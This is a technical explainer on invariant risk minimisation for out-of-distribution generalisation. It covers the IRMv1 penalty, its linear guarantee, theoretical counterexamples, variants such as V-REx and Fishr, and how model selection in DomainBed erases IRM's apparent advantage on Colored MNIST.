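        loss_B = average loss of w · Φ(x) on B
        g_A = derivative of loss_A with respect to w
        g_B = derivative of loss_B with respect to w
        total = total + (loss_A + loss_B) / 2 + λ · g_A · g_B
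    change the parameters of Φ to reduce total
```

The method adds only the environment labels and the product g_A · g_B to ordinary training. The last line has to differentiate through that product, which standard software does automatically.

The penalty can be awkward to optimise. It isn't convex, so the result can depend on where training starts, and a useless predictor that always answers zero has no penalty. In Arjovsky and colleagues' short sample program for the linear example, the penalty has 100,000 times the weight of the ordinary loss. Their main code starts with no penalty and later jumps to a high one, according to the notes to *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version on GitHub. This probably helps because the network learns to predict something before the penalty dominates the loss. *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, calls IRMv1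 the most widely adopted implementation of IRM but says its penalty is known to be hard to optimise.

### What the linear theorem guarantees

Low error and invariance in the training environments are useful only if they carry over to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over in a linear setting. The target is Y = Z₁ · γ + ε, where Z₁ holds the core features, γ is a fixed set of weights, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The model's inputs are d variables that mix Z₁ linearly with spurious features Z₂, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. A linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from these inputs.

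Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of the input. The theorem says that if the training environments are numerous and varied enough, a predictor built on Φ that is invariant across them is invariant across all possible environments. "Numerous enough" means more than

d − r + d/r

environments. With ten input variables, that is at least 20 environments for a representation of rank 1, and 8 for one of rank 5. Representations that keep more of the input need fewer environments.

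"Varied enough" means that the environments are in linear general position, which roughly requires each new environment to rule out some spurious solutions that the others allow. Two random halves of one dataset don't count as two environments, because they follow the same distribution. The condition is otherwise mild, since for a given relation between the inputs and the noise, it fails only for a set of input covariances of measure zero.

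Unlike the guarantee of Peters and colleagues, this one doesn't need a causal graph. It also covers inputs that mix causes and effects. But it concerns exact expectations, so it doesn't establish how much data IRM needs or whether gradient descent will find the invariant predictor.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem's requirement for the number of environments pessimistic. In the example above, d is 2 and r is 1, so the theorem requires at least four environments, although two were enough. They suspect that two are often enough because few wrong representations happen to have the same relation to the label in two different environments.

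Arjovsky and colleagues had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear representations, which include every neural network of practical interest. They tried to state a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it usually holds, but could not. The penalty is also weaker than the principle, because a zero gradient shows only that rescaling the prediction would not help, whereas the principle requires that no other function of the features would help either. They asked whether some predictors might satisfy the penalty but not the principle, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gave examples of such predictors. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) found further limits, including when there are too few environments.

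Other work covers the nonlinear case. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), added results on nonlinear predictors and the number of environments they need. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) tried an approach based on a causal model of the data. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved a guarantee for neural networks that can hold with as few as two environments.

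Their method has a stricter penalty. For each environment, a second network is trained to find any function of the chosen variables that still predicts the first network's errors. However, the guarantee covers only representations that keep or drop whole input variables. Such representations suit a table of measurements better than an image, where the core feature is not a fixed set of pixels.

### The first experiments

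Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the linear example, with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. In some versions they mixed the inputs together or added a hidden variable that influenced everything else. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and its error was usually at least ten times smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most of the true causes. The theorem would have required at least 13 environments, rather than three, for a representation of rank 10.

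Three of the four researchers who introduced invariant risk minimisation later took part in a test that was less favourable to it. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) designed three small linear problems and a scrambled version of each. They shuffled the spurious features in the test data and compared each method with an oracle that had learned to ignore those features.

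On a regression problem much like the one above, IRMv1 came close to the oracle. In the noisiest of the three environments, its squared error was 21.3, against 19.9 for the oracle and 24.2 for ERM. However, on a linear problem modelled on the cows and camels example, it misclassified 42% to 50% of the examples, slightly more than ERM, while the oracle made no errors. The spurious features in that problem can fit the training data perfectly, and a penalty computed from the training loss can detect little once the loss is near zero.

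In the third problem, the core feature separates the classes less cleanly than the spurious features do. IRMv1 did no better than guessing with three environments, but it approached the oracle's performance once there was about one more environment than there were spurious dimensions. This fits the theorem's condition on the number of environments. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) also studied the linear case in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* and found that small changes to the optimal regression could make IRMv1 unstable and sometimes worse than ERM.

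The best-known result is on Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than the digit does in training, but its correlation with the label reverses in the test. A classifier that uses only colour, fitted to the pooled training data, is 85% confident in its predictions. That is too high for the training environment where colour is right 80% of the time and too low for the one where it is right 90% of the time. Scaling the classifier's outputs down in the first environment and up in the second would reduce its loss, so IRMv1 penalises it. A classifier that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment, so it can be 75% confident and incur no penalty.

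The penalty on the colour classifier is small, though. With cross-entropy loss, the squared gradients add up to about 0.015, while the digit classifier's ordinary loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.28 higher than the colour classifier's. The digit classifier therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than this colour classifier only if λ is above about 19.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and reported the average accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations:

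| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |

IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training but 49.8 points higher in the test, where it came within about six points of the greyscale network. This was good evidence that the penalty can work in a nonlinear model with only two training environments, even without a theorem to guarantee it. The comparison with ERM is less conclusive than it looks, because the result depends on how the researchers tuned the penalty.

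The IRM network was not fully invariant. Its accuracy was 3.9 points lower in the test than in training, compared with 0.5 points for the greyscale network. A model that used colour on 5% of the images and the digit on the rest would have roughly the same gap. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output. The curves for the three environments were much closer together than for ERM, but they still separated at the extremes. They suspected that the network had too few examples at the extremes to detect the small differences between the training environments.

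### When the authors expect standard training to be enough

Arjovsky and colleagues did not present IRM as a general replacement for ERM. The two students in their paper's closing dialogue expect ERM to be enough for much image classification, where people produce the labels by looking at the images.

They say ERM may still fail if inputs in the new environment look unlike anything in training, or if there are too few examples for the size of the model. Their example of the second case has a cause that predicts the label perfectly, but only with very large weights, and an effect that can predict it perfectly in training with very small weights. ERM tends to find solutions with small weights, so it relies on the effect even though the labels contain no noise.

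The students are also wary of IRM when the model is too simple for the task. Suppose Y = X², and X is Gaussian with mean zero and a different variance in each environment. X is the only cause of Y, but the only invariant linear rule without a constant term is to always predict zero. For such models, one student would use cross-validation to reduce the weight of the penalty and "fall back to good old ERM".

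## When does invariant risk minimisation fail in theory?

IRMv1 checks whether rescaling a model's predictions would reduce the loss in any training environment. A model can pass this check and still rely on a spurious feature, sometimes more heavily than an ERM model does. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues gave a very small example in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*.

### A counterexample with two bits

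A simplified version of Colored MNIST has only a label and two bits, each equal to +1 or −1. The core bit X₁, which stands for the digit, differs from the label Y 10% of the time in every environment. The spurious bit X₂, which stands for colour, differs from Y 20% of the time in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Unlike in the original Colored MNIST, the core bit is the better predictor in training.

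Kamath and colleagues compared ERM with full IRM, in which the classifier can be any function of the representation, and with a scalar version, in which the classifier can only multiply the prediction by a number. IRMv1 approaches the scalar version as λ grows. With squared error, the methods predict the following values of Y when the core bit is +1. The prediction changes sign when both bits do.

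| Method | Spurious bit +1 | Spurious bit −1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 |
| Full IRM | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 |

Full IRM's prediction does not depend on the spurious bit. Scalar IRM's prediction changes by 0.66 when that bit flips, compared with 0.49 for ERM, which increases its loss in the test environment. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
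|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Full IRM | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ERM in the test, but the predictions it lists give 0.30. The ranking is the same.)

To see why the scalar version accepts such a predictor, write the prediction as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Let a = 0.8 be the correlation between the core bit and the label, and let b be the correlation between the spurious bit and the label, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. Rescaling the prediction brings no gain if

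w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂

This has to hold for both values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625. If w₂ = 0, the result is either full IRM's rule or the useless rule that always predicts zero. If w₁ = 0.625, b drops out of the equation and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)) = ±0.331. The solution with w₂ = +0.331 has the lowest training loss, so scalar IRM picks it.

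This solution passes the check because two errors cancel. In the first training environment, the best predictions are 0.946 when the bits agree and 0.385 when they differ. Scalar IRM predicts 0.956 and 0.294, which is slightly too high when the bits agree (the more common case) and too low when they differ. Scaling the predictions down would reduce the first error but increase the second. These effects balance exactly, both here and in the second environment, where the best predictions are 0.929 and 0.5.

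Full IRM rules out the same predictor. The predictor's output takes a different value for each combination of the two bits, so a classifier that can be any function of that output could adjust each of the four values separately. The best adjustments differ between the environments, so no single classifier is optimal in both. Gu and colleagues' method, which trains a second network to detect any remaining pattern in the errors, is one attempt to enforce this stricter condition.

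More environments of the same kind don't help if the spurious bit is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. Increasing λ makes this worse, because it moves IRMv1 from ERM's solution towards the scalar one. Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes additive noise that is independent of the core features, and sign flips don't meet that assumption.

However, Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out that the extra solutions in this example exist only if the core bit is wrong less than 14.6% of the time or more than 85.4%. In the original Colored MNIST it is wrong 25% of the time, so IRMv1 avoids this fault there. All three predictors in the table also have the same sign as the core bit, so a classifier based on any of them would be right 90% of the time in the test. The fault affects only the confidence of the predictions. When Kamath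 and colleagues trained networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, although the theory predicted a worse one. The predicted failure was clearer in a network that processed digit and colour in separate branches.

### Choosing between invariant predictors

Full IRM can also fail when there is more than one invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two features, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. Used alone, either feature gives an expected label of 0.3 times its value in every environment, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. The environments differ in how often the second feature is zero. It predicts the label slightly better than the first feature where it is rarely zero, but barely helps predict the label where it is nearly always zero.

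If the second feature is rarely zero in any training environment, IRM selects it because its training loss is lower. The feature's relation to the label stays the same across environments, but its usefulness can change. In the worst test environment its loss approaches 0.5, the same as always predicting zero, while the first feature's loss is 0.47 in every environment.

This problem does not arise in every setting. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, under two conditions on the environments, a set of measured variables is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects. Many sets can qualify, and the smallest contains only the direct causes. If there are no hidden common causes, the choice between these sets is harmless, because variables that are neither causes nor effects add no information about the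 label once the direct causes are known.

### How many environments the linear case needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski asked in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. The core features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c, and the spurious features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e². The core features have the same distribution given y in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment. The learner sees a function of both sets of features. The theory assumes unlimited data, so small samples cannot explain IRM's failures in this model.

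Suppose that function is linear and there are d_e spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

For example, suppose two spurious features have variance 1, and their means for y = +1 are (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM does not rule it out. This classifier is right 98.3% of the time in training, but only 1.7% of the time in a new environment with means (−2, −1). A third training environment with means (2, 2) would rule it out,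 because the mean of the sum would be 4.

The general proof uses the same idea. It requires a direction p in the space of spurious features for which p·μ_e = c·σ_e² in every environment, with the same constant c. The best weight on a Gaussian feature of this kind is twice its mean divided by its variance, so here it is 2c in every environment. Each environment contributes one linear equation in d_e unknowns. If the means are linearly independent, a solution exists when there are at most d_e environments. With more environments, a solution exists only by coincidence.

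Even a predictor that ignores the core features can pass IRM's test. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that such a predictor can make fewer errors in training than the best invariant one if the spurious direction separates the two labels better than the core features do. In the example above, this happens whenever a predictor that uses only the core features is right less than 98.3% of the time.

The new threshold is lower than Arjovsky and colleagues' requirement of more than d − r + d/r environments, which depends on the dimension of the whole input and would be in the thousands for an ordinary image. The new threshold may still be hard to meet, because nobody knows how many spurious features a real image dataset contains, and most datasets have only a few environments. Colored MNIST meets it, with one spurious feature and two training environments. The threshold also matches an experiment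 by Aubin and colleagues, in which IRMv1 began to work once there was about one more environment than spurious dimensions.

### A nonlinear predictor that only looks invariant

When the learner sees a nonlinear function of the features, adding environments no longer removes the wrong solutions one by one. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the best invariant one on almost all the training data and matches ERM almost everywhere in a sufficiently different test environment:

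1. For each label in each training environment, put a ball around the mean of the spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the core features.
3. Outside them, use all the features in the way ERM would.

This works because Gaussian data in many dimensions lie at a predictable distance from their mean. If the variance is 1, most examples are about √d_e away. A ball with a squared radius of κ·d_e, for some κ above 1, misses at most

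exp(−d_e · min(κ − 1, (κ − 1)²) / 8)

of the examples. With 100 spurious features and κ = 2, that is about four in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks roughly with the square of this share, so it is negligible. On the few examples outside the balls, ERM's rule has a lower loss than the invariant one, so the whole objective can prefer the impostor.

In the test environment, the spurious features may have moved away from all the balls. With two training environments and the same 100 features, if the new mean is 34 units from every training mean and its mirror image, the theorem guarantees that the predictor classifies at least 97.8% of test examples as ERM would. For comparison, examples typically lie 10 units from their own mean. If the spurious correlation also reverses strongly enough, the error rate is above 97.5% minus a small correction.

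The theorem shows that IRM's objective puts almost no constraint on inputs unlike those in training. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find the predictor used in the proof, which would require a network to learn to switch rules near the edge of its training data. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also needs environments that barely overlap. It doesn't apply to Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit and colour occurs in every environment, leaving no region outside the training data where the predictor could follow a different rule.

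### When IRM has something to gain

Even when IRM works, it may have no advantage over ERM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples each method needs for different kinds of data.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change between environments but the relation between the complete input and the label doesn't. This is roughly the situation when people label photographs by looking at them, since a cow on sand is still a cow. ERM then converges to the right predictor if the model is flexible enough and every kind of input occurs in training. To come within ν of the lowest possible risk with probability at least 1 − δ, these numbers of examples are enough:

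- ERM: (8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)
- IRM: (8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate predictors and L is an upper limit on the loss. IRM has a second requirement, but it doesn't grow with |H|, so it becomes unimportant for large models. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, the figure for IRM is only 4% higher, so neither method has a clear advantage.

The picture changes if the spurious feature is an effect of the label, which makes the data anti-causal, or if a hidden factor influences both the label and the spurious feature, which is called confounding. ERM then keeps using the spurious feature however much data it has. Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM can get close to the right predictor with

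(16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L′ limits the gradient that IRM penalises and ε is the squared distance between the weights IRM finds and the ideal ones. Halving the distance reduces ε to a quarter, so it takes 16 times as many examples by this formula. Their first proof contained an error, which they later corrected without changing the main findings.

IRM's guarantee covers linear and polynomial relations, and it needs varied environments. For a polynomial of degree p in n inputs, the required number of environments grows as nᵖ. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and p = 2, nᵖ is over 600,000. The guarantee shows that IRM can have an advantage in principle, but it doesn't explain success with two environments.

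Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. In the covariate-shift version, the labels contain no errors, and colour correlates with the label only because the researchers kept some combinations of digit and colour more often than others. IRM and ERM did about equally well on this version. IRM had a lower test error than ERM on the original anti-causal version, on a confounded version in which colour indicates whether the label is wrong, and on a mixture of the two. On the confounded version, ERM's error was 70% and IRM's was 45%, which is only a little better than guessing.

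*When Shift Happens* (2026) gives confounding a different role. It uses shifts in hidden confounding to explain the empirical findings that ERM can rival methods designed for new environments and that using non-causal inputs can improve accuracy there. This account is compatible with that of Ahuja and colleagues, who assume that the relation between the core features and the label stays the same under the shift. If a hidden factor changes that relation as well, there may be no useful invariant predictor for IRM to find.

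### What the main variants fix

**Risk extrapolation.** V-REx, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2021), drops the gradient penalty and penalises differences between the environments' losses:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β · Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f))

Here m is the number of training environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this penalty ties the method less closely to a particular constraint on the classifier. The penalty also solves the two-bit example. The loss of any fixed predictor changes linearly with the error rate of the spurious bit, so a predictor with equal losses at error rates of 20% and 25% has the same loss at 50%, where the spurious bit is pure noise. The best predictor at 50% uses only the core bit, so a very large penalty selects the same rule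 as full IRM.

But equal losses are the wrong target when labels are noisier in some environments than in others. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example with one cause and one effect of Y, predicting Y from its cause gives an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because the noise in Y differs, and V-REx penalises that difference. The only weights that equalise the errors are 0 on the cause and 1 on the effect, which give an error of 1 in both environments. A large V-REx penalty would therefore select the effect, which IRM is designed to reject.

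**IRM games.** *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction to a scalar classifier. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with their average. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the average's loss in its own environment. The goal is an equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone would not reduce the loss in its environment. If each classifier can change the average to any function, the average at equilibrium must be optimal in every environment at once, which is the condition in full IRM. The classifiers can be nonlinear, so the bad solution to the two-bit problem no longer qualifies. However, the alternating updates can cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

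**The information bottleneck.** *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies classification tasks where the core features completely determine the label. A predictor that mixes core and spurious features can then also be perfect in every training environment, so a test for invariance cannot distinguish it from one that uses only core features. Aubin and colleagues' linear cows and camels problem, where IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM, has this difficulty. The bottleneck version of IRM adds a penalty on the information in the representation, or in practice on its variance. Among predictors that fit equally well, training then favours one that discards redundant features. But if the spurious features alone can predict every training label, the penalty does not favour the core features over them.

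**Gradient variances.** *Fishr* (Rame, Dancette and Cord, 2021) computes the gradient of the loss for each example and penalises differences between environments in the variance of these gradients. IRMv1 uses only the average gradient in each environment, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. For the core-bit predictor in the two-bit example, the variance of the gradient that IRMv1 uses is 0.230 in both training environments. For scalar IRM's predictor it is 0.091 in one and 0.109 in the other, so Fishr would penalise it. Like V-REx, however, Fishr is sensitive to differences in label noise. In the example with one cause and one effect, the gradient variance for the cause is four times as large in the second environment as in the first.

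The problems with too few environments and unfamiliar inputs remain. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their theorems to the alternatives available in 2020, including V-REx. Their nonlinear construction should also be a problem for later variants, because it differs from the invariant predictor on so little of the training data that a penalty computed on that data can hardly detect it. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that invariant objectives can fail if the environment labels don't expose the relevant mechanism, or if the representation is invariant only because it has lost all useful information.

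### How different the environments must be

Larger differences between environments make a spurious feature easier for IRMv1 to detect. In Colored MNIST, colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and λ has to exceed about 19 before the digit classifier has a lower objective than the colour classifier. If the figures were 70% and 100% instead, the pooled data would be the same, so ERM would learn the same classifier. But the colour classifier's penalty would be nine times as large, so a λ just above 2 would be enough.

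Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue more broadly that large differences between training environments help any method, including ERM. In one experiment, they replaced the training environment where colour was wrong 20% of the time with one where it was wrong 50% of the time. ERM's test accuracy rose from 28.3% to 49.5%, and IRM's from 15.2% to 57.4%. A network trained on grey images scored 64.5%.

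This experiment moved the environments further apart, but it also lowered colour's accuracy on the pooled data from 85% to 70%, below the digit's 75%. That drop alone favours the digit under ERM, however far apart the environments are. A cleaner test would vary the distance between environments while holding colour's average accuracy fixed, as in the calculation with 70% and 100%.

Zheng and Teng also offer a theorem. They assume that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most α between any two of the E environments. They then bound the share of environments in which an estimate is far from the correct labelling rule by

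1 − (α + log 2)/log(E − 1) + √(log(1/δ)/(2E))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound gets smaller as α grows, which they take as evidence that larger shifts help. It applies only if E is at least 2eᵅ + 1, so α = 5 already requires 298 environments.

The theorem can't be correct as stated. α is only an upper limit, so with a large α, both identical and very different environments satisfy the assumption. The bound is also meant to hold for estimates produced by any method. With 1,001 environments, α = 6.2 and δ = 5%, it would limit failures to about 4% of the environments even for a classifier that is wrong on every example. The formula resembles Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum for the error, not a maximum. The paper's simpler linear example supports a more modest conclusion, that ERM puts little weight on an effect of the label when that effect is very noisy.

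How environments vary matters as well as how much they vary. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of two-bit environments in which only the spurious bit's error rate changes at first, and only the core bit's changes after that. Even infinitely many training environments from the first part would not be enough to learn what happens in the second. An analytic function is a very smooth function whose behaviour on a small range determines it everywhere. If the probabilities follow such a function, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify all the invariant predictors, provided that inputs and labels take finitely many values. For the scalar version, their proof needs a continuous range of environments.

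### How many samples each environment needs

With finite data, exact invariance is too strict a requirement. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the core bit is wrong 25% of the time and the spurious bit is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Both versions of IRM find the invariant predictor in this setting. But when they changed these rates by half a percentage point or less to imitate sampling error, scalar IRM could satisfy its condition in all three environments only with a useless predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 still worked at small values of λ, but switched abruptly to predicting zero when λ became large enough. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to reject spurious features but weak enough to allow for sampling error, and the right range depends on the amount of data. Ahuja and colleagues loosen the constraint for the same reason.

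*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a rule for how many samples each environment needs. This number falls in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of environments, down to a minimum that further environments cannot reduce. Such a minimum is plausible, but the proof of the rule is invalid. It assumes that one model fitted to all the environments has a training loss no higher than that of separate models fitted to each, but the separate models fit their own training data at least as well as the shared model does.

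*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) takes from IRM the idea that some unknown projection of the features connects the training and target distributions. Under this assumption, it shows that a learner can manage with far less target data. This is a weaker result than IRM aimed for, which was to generalise without any target data.

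## Does invariant risk minimisation win when all methods are tuned alike?

IRM does not win on average. In DomainBed, a large comparison that uses the same networks, data and tuning budget for every method, IRM's average accuracy is about one point below ERM's. On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by a wide margin when hyperparameters are chosen using test data, but both methods score about 10% when they are chosen using only the training environments.

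Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, ran this comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They wanted to know how useful the many methods designed to work in new environments are in realistic conditions. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters, so nobody could tell whether a higher score came from the method or from the tuning.

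### Three ways to choose a model

Every training method leaves some choices open, such as the learning rate and, for IRM, the penalty weight λ. The usual approach is to train several models and keep the one that does best on validation data from the same distribution as the test data. When the test environment is new, no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete, and they compare three rules:

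- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back part of each training environment, pool these parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out.** Train on all the training environments except one, measure accuracy on that one, and repeat for each environment. Keep the hyperparameters with the best average and retrain on everything. This assumes that the training and test environments are all draws from one wider population of environments.
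- **Oracle selection.** Keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment.

A real user cannot apply the third rule, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They also allowed it only one evaluation per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training, which ruled out early stopping. The rule is useful as a diagnostic because it can show whether a search produced any good models at all.

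The first two rules suit IRM badly. Dropping unstable features, as IRM is meant to do, lowers accuracy in the training environments, and training-domain validation selects for that accuracy. On Colored MNIST, it selects a network that uses only the colour (85%) over one that uses only the digit (75%). When there are two training environments, leave-one-domain-out trains each trial model on only one of them. IRM then has no second environment for comparison, so the ordinary ERM solution satisfies its constraint.

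### What DomainBed compares

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments.

| Dataset | What differs between environments |
|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often the colour agrees with the label |
| Rotated MNIST | The angle of the digits, from 0° to 75° |
| VLCS | Which of four photo collections the image comes from |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons or sketches |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures or ordinary photos |
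| Terra Incognita | The location of the camera trap |
| DomainNet | Six styles, including paintings and quick drawings |

Each environment takes a turn as the test environment. For every method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and trained a network with each. They used 80% of the data in each environment for training and final evaluation, and the other 20% for selection. They repeated the whole study twice more with new random choices so that the error bars would include luck in the tuning. With nine methods, they trained 45,900 networks. For the published version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), they ran the study again with fourteen methods and 58,000 networks.

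On the five datasets not based on MNIST, every method started from a standard image network (ResNet-50) pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. DomainBed's version of group DRO treats each training environment as a group, rather than each combination of label and spurious feature.

Giving IRM and ERM 20 trials each does not quite give them an equal chance, because IRM's trials must also cover two extra hyperparameters, the penalty weight and the length of the warm-up before the penalty takes full effect. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ERM 100 trials on PACS, its accuracy under training-domain validation barely changed (85.2%, compared with 85.5% before), but they report no such check for IRM.

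### Selection decides the result on Colored MNIST

With the reversed environment as the test, DomainBed has the same design as the original Colored MNIST experiment. These are the test accuracies in the first version of the paper:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Oracle | 30.0% | 65.2% | 37.4% |

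A classifier that uses colour alone scores 10%. All three selection rules pick from networks trained with the same 20 hyperparameter settings, so the search for IRM did produce networks that relied mostly on the digit, but training-domain validation rejected them.

The search range supports the same conclusion. The published version draws λ between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 12 of every 20 random draws would be above 19, roughly the level at which the IRMv1 objective starts to favour the digit over the colour.

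Oracle selection also triples ERM's accuracy, which leaves IRM with a smaller advantage than the original comparison suggested. Arjovsky and colleagues reported a gap of about 50 points between IRM and ERM in 2019. The gap is 35 points in the first version of DomainBed, where ERM gets the same access to test data. In the published version it is 30 points, with ERM at 28.7%, IRM at 58.5% and group DRO at 36.8%.

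DomainBed's headline figure for Colored MNIST hides all this because it averages over three test environments. Under training-domain validation, every method in the first version scores about 52%, the average of two scores around 73% and one of 10%. The two higher scores come from easier tasks. For example, when colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in the test environment, it does so 80% and 10% of the time in the training environments, or 45% overall. Colour is then almost useless on the pooled data, and ERM learns to read the digit without any help.

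Leave-one-domain-out does even worse on these easier tasks. In the published version, ERM's accuracy on both drops to 50%, the same as guessing. Leave-one-domain-out probably selects hyperparameters that barely train the network, because a network that has learned nothing gets half the answers right, while one trained in one environment gets most of them wrong when scored in another with the opposite colours.

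### Where the original settings came from

In their experiments with linear data, Arjovsky and colleagues tuned the penalty weight λ on one of the three training environments, but they name no validation set for Colored MNIST. They cannot have chosen λ for that experiment by accuracy in the training environments, because the IRM network scored well below the ERM network there. That criterion would have set λ close to zero. It seems most likely that they relied on the test environment or on their knowledge of how the dataset was built.

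The settings are also unusual. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) based their code on the official implementation and set λ to 1 for the first 100 training steps and to 10,000 for the remaining 400. Few people would choose this schedule without some evidence of which networks do well when the colours reverse.

Choe and colleagues do state how they tuned a similar experiment with text. They took film reviews labelled positive or negative, flipped a quarter of the labels, and ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. They reversed the punctuation in the test environment. IRMv1 scored 61.4% there, almost the same as a model trained without the misleading punctuation (61.5%), while ERM scored 30.4%. But they tried 50 hyperparameter settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over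 three test sets, including the one with reversed punctuation. This is oracle selection, so the result shows that a good IRMv1 model exists for this task, but not that a user could have found it.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes many of the low scores in DomainBed to the validation data, which contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. As a result, the models that score best in validation often don't score best on the test data. This is a fair defence of IRM on Colored MNIST but a weaker one elsewhere, because IRM falls behind ERM on most of the other datasets even with oracle selection.

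### The averages over seven datasets

Both versions of the paper give the average test accuracy over all seven datasets.

| Selection rule | Version | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 2020 | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| | 2021 | 66.6% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 2020 | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| | 2021 | 63.2% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Oracle | 2020 | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
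| | 2021 | 68.7% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

IRM beats ERM only once, by 0.3 points, with oracle selection in the first version. That lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. In the published version, those averages are 66.7% and 70.5%.

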